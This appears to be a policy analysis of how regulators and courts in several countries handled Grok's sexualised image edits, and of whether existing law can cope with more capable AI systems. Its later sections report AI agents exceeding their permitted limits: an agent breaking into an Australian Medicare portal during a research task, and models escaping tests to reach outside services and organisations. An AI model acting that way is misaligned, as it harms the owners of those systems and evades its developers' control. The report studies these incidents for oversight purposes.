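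The EU goes further by deciding in advance which authority leads. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment investigates cross-border cases. It sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, and if they object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. X's main establishment is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission itself enforces the largest platforms' duties on systemic risk.

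These rules spared X from facing 27 sets of regulators, and a final decision would apply across the EU. The drawback is that the other regulators have to wait for the lead authority. The GDPR lets another country's regulator order urgent measures in its own territory for up to three months, but none appears to have done so against X over Grok.

The lead system also does not apply to a company with no establishment in the EU, so Italy could act alone against Clothoff's operator in the British Virgin Islands. If xAI has no establishment in the EU, any national privacy regulator could open a case on the standalone Grok app. The system does not bind criminal prosecutors or courts hearing private claims either. The search of X's Paris office and the Amsterdam injunction, probably the two most forceful European steps, were both taken outside it.

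### The American states

On 23 January, 35 American attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter demanding specific answers from the company. The online safety regulators never published a joint demand of this kind. Only two of the states, Virginia and Oregon, went on to sue together. They shared an outside law firm, which probably saved them from paying twice for the same research.

### One request from three countries

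On 14 January, X limited the public Grok account for users worldwide, but its geoblock on pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW.

Suppose Anna lives in London, and on 20 January three people in different countries ask Grok, inside X, for the same picture of her in a bikini.

| User's location | What happens to the request |
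|---|---|
| London | X has promised to refuse it, because the geoblock covers Britain |
| San Francisco | X has promised to refuse it only if such a picture is illegal there |
| Jakarta | Indonesia has blocked Grok, so if the block works, even a request for Anna in a winter coat fails |

TechSpot reported that the geoblock covered Britain. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that on 15 January the Associated Press could still generate images of people in bikinis from a free account based in California. This may not have broken X's promise, because many laws on sexual deepfakes do not cover a woman in a bikini. The Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026) described American law on such images as "not yet clear". A company that blocks only what is clearly illegal can block very little in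 a country where the law is unclear.

The geoblock does not stop a user in San Francisco from posting the picture of Anna on X, where her clients in London can see it. Rachel Morrogh, the chief executive of Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, raised this objection the day after X's announcement, saying that users abroad could presumably still alter images of people in countries where doing so was illegal (Law Society Gazette, *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’*, 2026).

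Each rule depends on a different person's location. X's geoblock depends on where the user is, the Amsterdam order on where the person in the picture lives, and Ofcom's powers on whether people in Britain can see the image. A company can satisfy all three only by refusing these edits everywhere or by knowing a great deal about everyone involved.

A serious argument for restriction by country is that countries disagree about sexual images and free speech, so applying the strictest law worldwide would let any government censor people who had no vote in choosing it. The argument is weaker for fake nudes of real people, which X and xAI themselves say Grok should not make. They could apply that rule everywhere without any country imposing its law on another.

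### American pressure on Britain

By the time of the Grok scandal, the US government had been attacking European platform rules for months. *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations* (Lima-Strong and Jahangir, 2025) described a campaign in August 2025 that used trade talks, diplomacy and congressional investigations. In December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which published the best-known estimate of Grok's images a month later.

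The US government reacted within days when British ministers suggested that they might support blocking X. On 13 January Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, told GB News that "nothing is off the table" if Britain went ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X*. The Daily Caller News Foundation pointed out that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had used the same phrase about X. Rogers also called the idea a "Russia-style" ban to protect people from "bikini images", according to The Independent's *US warns UK against 'Russia-style' ban on Musk's X*, but the images also included sexualised pictures of children.

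The Telegraph reported more specific threats, according to Eastern Eye: the State Department was considering a travel ban on British officials, and people in Washington planned to question, or even subpoena, Ofcom staff who visited the United States. The second claim came from an unnamed source, and neither plan appears to have gone ahead.

British officials publicly stood by the investigation. On 15 January Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she would "not rest until all social media platforms meet their legal duties", and Ofcom said its investigation would continue. On 1 February the Free Speech Union's *US Under Secretary of State warns UK government has "authoritarian intentions"* (2026) reported that Rogers had said Congress would legislate against Ofcom. She objected to the idea that Britain "gets to tell Americans what to think and say". Ofcom's case concerns what people in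 Britain encounter, whereas her complaint would fit an order that changed Grok worldwide.

Britain never blocked X, but the threats may not be why. X restricted the Grok account the day after Rogers spoke, which weakened the case for a block, and Ofcom continued its investigation.

### American pressure on France and the EU

Paris prosecutors investigating X tried to cooperate with American authorities. Petrequin (2026) reported in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”* that in March the prosecutors told the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that they suspected somebody had orchestrated the controversy to raise the companies' value. They also shared parts of their file with the attorneys general of California and New York, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French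 counterpart investigating X* (2026).

In mid-April the US Justice Department refused to help the French prosecutors. In a letter seen by the Wall Street Journal, its officials called the French requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding". An xAI official thanked the department. The prosecutors replied that they knew of no such letter and that the French constitution guaranteed the independence of the judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*).

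The refusal closed the normal legal route for compelling Musk and other X executives to answer questions in the United States. The case continued, and prosecutors asked for a judicial investigation less than three weeks later. Musk's absence from his voluntary interview on 20 April is weaker evidence of the refusal's effect, because he might have stayed away anyway.

The main threats against the EU were about trade. *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, predicted that the US Trade Representative would begin with an investigation under Section 301, a law that can lead to tariffs. It also reported that officials in Brussels privately thought the attacks were more likely to hinder than help their efforts to simplify EU rules.

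In September, the Justice Department backed X's court challenge to a €120 million fine. Brett Shumate, the head of the department's Civil Division, said it would "not tolerate" regulatory overreach against American companies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens, according to Cook and Chan.

It is hard to show that this pressure changed what the Commission did. In 2026 it fined Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned, while its cases against X and Meta remained open, a pattern that would fit wariness of Washington. But it had fined X in December 2025, and it issued preliminary findings against Meta on 3 December 2026. The Grok case is less than a year old, so its pace is weak evidence either way.

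### Many threats or many separate answers

Some evidence suggests that countries acting separately worked well. In January, X faced threats from several countries at once, and within a fortnight it limited the public Grok account for users everywhere. Countries did not have to agree on a joint text first, and Indonesia could act on 10 January because it did not have to wait for Ofcom's evidence.

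Authorities are harder to pressure when they act separately. The US government could threaten Ofcom and refuse to help French prosecutors, but it had no obvious way to pressure a Dutch foundation suing in Amsterdam. A single international investigation would have given the US one target, and would probably have moved only as fast as its most cautious member.

But the same separation helped the company after the first fortnight, because regulators had to establish the same facts several times. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok had done. He also said Ofcom's head of legal was one of two people in court that week against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. Evidence that another regulator has already gathered is valuable in these conditions.

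Canada's privacy commissioner offered some of that help in June by publishing findings that included what X and xAI had written in their risk assessments. Any regulator could read them without a treaty or an information-sharing agreement. This sort of coordination takes few resources, but the findings came five months after the surge and could not replace the underlying documents.

Parallel action seems better at stopping abuse that is already public, while shared evidence matters more for checking whether a fix has worked. To get access to Grok restored, X and xAI reportedly promised the Philippines much more than they promised Malaysia or Indonesia, which shows what authorities lost by negotiating alone. If other regulators had compared these terms and asked for the Philippine ones, xAI would have had to explain why it could withdraw a feature in the Philippines but not in the UK.

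## What the cases suggest about enforcement against more capable systems

Authorities had advantages against Grok that they may not have against other AI systems. Anyone could see the pictures on X, researchers could count them, and viewers could recognise many of the people in them. Many countries had already outlawed sexual images of children and the sharing of fake nudes without consent, and X and xAI agreed that Grok should not make such images. X could change the public Grok account for everybody overnight. Even so, no authority had fined either company over the images by early December 2026.

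The same laws may work less well against any harm that is harder to see or prove. But much of the record comes from one corporate group that has disputed a good deal of what regulators told it, and other developers may behave differently. It also matters which of the advantages a particular harm lacks. The table compares Grok's images with two other harms that authorities are pursuing AI developers over. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by browsing the web and running programs, without a person approving each one.

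| | Sexual images on X | Chatbot that allegedly encourages self-harm | Break-in by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see what the system did? | Yes, in public posts | Sometimes, in the user's chat history | Rarely, because the developer holds the main records |
| Does the victim know? | Often, once somebody finds the picture | The user or family usually knows of the injury | Possibly not until the developer reports it |
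| Is the conduct clearly unlawful? | Mostly | Disputed | Yes for a human hacker, less clear for a developer |
| Can the developer stop it quickly? | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it still controls the model |

The American cases in the middle column include a suit that eight states filed against OpenAI in October. The states alleged that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A family can give a chat history to a lawyer, so these cases don't depend entirely on the company's records. Break-ins are much harder to investigate from outside the company.

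### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data about the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026), officials said the agent was working on a health research task. If that account is complete, nobody had told the agent to hack the portal.

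The government learned of the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). The article also reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too.

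Authorities responded to Grok quickly largely because they could see what was happening. India sent X its notice four days after the photo-editing feature appeared. If Indian officials had taken about three months to find out what was happening, as the Australians did, they would have sent their notice around the beginning of April, after the Amsterdam court issued its injunction.

Evidence would also be harder to get from outside the company. AI Forensics could study 20,000 of Grok's images without xAI's help, but if an AI agent hacks a system, the system's owner has only logs that may show that somebody entered and what they opened. The developer holds the agent's instructions, its record of each step and any warnings from the company's monitoring. An authority needs these records to judge whether the developer was careless, and has to demand them from the company it is investigating.

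Breaking into a computer system is a crime almost everywhere, but a prosecutor normally has to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff may have learned of the access only afterwards. French prosecutors face the same difficulty over pictures that no X employee saw before they appeared. A civil claim that OpenAI failed to contain its agent would be easier to prove.

Data breach laws don't fill the gap. The GDPR, for example, generally requires an organisation to tell its regulator about a breach of the personal data it controls within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If a developer's agent breaks into somebody else's system, the developer may know long before the victim does, but the duty to notify falls on the victim.

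### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over AI developers, whether or not they also run a large platform. Since August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are used to run chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk of losing control of a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

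The European Commission can demand information and fine a company just for refusing to answer, according to The Next Web. Under *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. *Article 93* lets it require safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concerns. It can also tell a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

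The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to manage the risk that its most powerful model escapes control, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum for supplying a banned nudify tool is 7%, so the EU can fine a large company more than twice as much for that violation.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose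 models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make the shortage easier to manage, although those companies can also afford the most lawyers.

Two incidents from the summer are the first real test of enforcement against more capable systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that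 the Commission's first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Among other things, it wanted to know whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it has not formally accused either company of anything.

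The Commission opened its Grok case 28 days after X added the photo-editing feature. Even if it opens these cases in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Part of that delay was unavoidable because its power to enforce began only in August.

### The research exemption

The main legal objection is that the AI Act does not cover the two incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", and lawyers questioned its reach in October because both incidents happened during tests. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use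 its powers over an unreleased model.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties of advanced providers apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches the internet and enters another company's systems has affected the real world. But the Act's definition of such testing assumes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and a company would say that an accidental escape from a closed test is not one.

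Enforcement may depend largely on whether a developer was testing its model or using it. Many companies use new models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers this use, and sets out several readings under which it would. On one reading, a company puts a system "into service" when its own staff start relying on it. Apollo Research reads the testing exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. On Apollo's reading, the exemption would not protect a company whose agent broke into a system while doing ordinary work for its staff, though some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models. The Medicare agent's health research task might count as such work, but the breach was in Australia, which would complicate a European case.

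The Commission's position seems better suited to the Act's purpose, since a duty to manage loss of control would be nearly useless if it began only at release. But the companies' position fits the wording of the exemption better, so a court may eventually have to choose between them. The dispute resembles Ofcom's problem with the standalone Grok app, where the law covers sharing a picture but mostly not making it. In both cases, lawmakers tied a company's duties to offering something to the public, but the harm can happen before then.

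A case over a missing report may be easier to bring, because an authority can prove the breach from paperwork, as it can with a failure to assess a risk before launch. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act requires about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI could still argue about the date, because the incident happened before the Commission could impose fines.

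A successful case might not achieve much if the remedy were limited to the European market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead require safeguards, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

### American suits against the developers themselves

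On 12 November Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which David Chiu had used against nudify sites. The four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits' lawyer is Matthew Platkin, whose firm also represents Virginia and Oregon in the Grok cases.

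The complaint names five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities across the board
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
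- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control

Chiu borrowed statutes that forbid particular kinds of sexual image. The nonprofits can probably do something similar for hacking, which California and federal law prohibit. A statute that forbids building a more capable model is much harder to name, so to challenge that, the nonprofits rely largely on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets courts stop activities that endanger public health or interfere with people's property.

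They use the companies' own statements as evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk has said that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". These remarks make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But the remarks are forecasts about AI as a whole, while the risk assessments that Canada's privacy commissioner examined concerned a particular product that had already caused harm.

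The companies have other good answers. Chiu sought to shut down sites whose main product was allegedly illegal, whereas an order against all new models would also stop a great deal of lawful work. California's legislature has also chosen to regulate frontier models, so a judge may be reluctant to forbid them. As Pistillo notes, the state's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally.

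The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which a public prosecutor like Chiu doesn't have to do. They say they did, because they had to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, so proving the loss may be easier than getting the remedy they want. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the complaint and none of the companies had responded to it in court.

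Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, the same kind of claim that Virginia makes about Grok. In September he asked a court in Highlands County to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. A judge could grant it more easily than a general freeze because it applies to one company and includes a way to resume work.

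After Florida's filing, OpenAI announced through a spokesperson that training of its most capable models was on hold and would restart only once it had more safeguards. The pause resembles X's changes to Grok in January, which also came before any court ruling. But Altman had already backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the statement does not show that the filing caused the pause.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

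Most of these remedies depend on the developer still controlling the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, every request passes through the company, which can filter it, suspend the user or switch the model off. xAI could change Grok overnight because it ran Grok this way.

Some developers publish their models' weights instead. Anyone can download the files and run the model on their own computer or a rented one, without contacting the developer again. The developer usually has no list of who holds copies and no way to disable them. Copying the files is easy, so people can replace deleted copies as long as one survives somewhere. This makes a recall much harder than it is for cars, which can't be copied this way and usually have registered owners.

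The Commission could still order a company to withdraw a model after its weights are published. That would end official downloads, and large hosting sites would probably comply, which would deter casual users. But the people most determined to misuse the model would be the least likely to delete their copies. Although publishing the weights doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, those duties are most effective before release. A later fine can punish the developer and warn others, but it can't recall the copies. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which makes the Commission's questions about how providers secure their models more important than they may sound.

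Suppose Anna's colleague, from the earlier example, makes the fake with a downloaded model. X's geoblock would not stop him, and a daily penalty like the one in Amsterdam would have no effect on a copy that its developer cannot control. The police could still charge him, and a platform could still remove the picture if he posted it. If a downloaded agent broke into a computer system, though, there might be no picture to remove and no obvious suspect.

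### Whether existing law scales

The image cases are good evidence for the view that existing law can cope with more capable systems. The Amsterdam judge applied a general rule against improper conduct to images of invented children, and Chiu used a business statute against nudify sites. Judges could apply similar rules to a company that lets an AI agent act unchecked on other people's computers. The developers of the most capable models are also easier to find than the owners of nudify sites because they are few and well known, and they have assets, offices and business customers that they do not want to lose.

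The Dutch case is perhaps the best example to follow, because Offlimits needed only a few tests to obtain an order backed by daily penalties. A court could make a similar order requiring an agent to stay out of systems it has no permission to enter. The AI Act also gives the Commission power over the developer's own conduct, which Ofcom lacked with xAI's app. If the Commission's reading of the research exemption is right, it can ask a company how it tests its models even before anyone outside the company has used them.

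The case against is that those successes depended on the system or its harm being public. Offlimits could test Grok because it was open to the public, and outsiders have no such access to an unreleased agent. Indonesia and Malaysia acted within two weeks because the harm was publicly visible. Blocking, the fastest tool any government used, would also have done nothing for Australia, because cutting off residents' access to a chatbot doesn't stop an agent running on servers abroad from attacking government websites.

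The severity of a single incident also affects how much enforcement can achieve afterwards. Each of Grok's fake pictures could do lasting harm to a person, but the harm was spread over many pictures, so stopping the later ones was still worthwhile. A single intrusion into a hospital network or an electricity grid might do most of its damage in an hour, and an injunction five weeks later would help only with the next incident. Touzet warned that regulators should not ignore biological and loss-of-control risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

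Both arguments are partly right, and they concern different stages of enforcement. Existing law looks capable of punishing a known company and forcing it to improve, though slowly. It is much weaker at preventing a first incident or discovering one that a developer has not disclosed, and no remedy works well once a model's weights are public. More staff or larger fines would help regulators punish companies more than they would help them discover incidents.

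The Medicare breach suggests a modest remedy for late discovery, which is to require developers to promptly tell a system's owner when their agent has entered it without permission. This duty would apply whether or not the model was on the market, and an authority would not have to prove intent. It would still depend on the company noticing what its agent had done and being willing to admit it. The missing RubyGems report suggests that a reporting rule needs a credible penalty.
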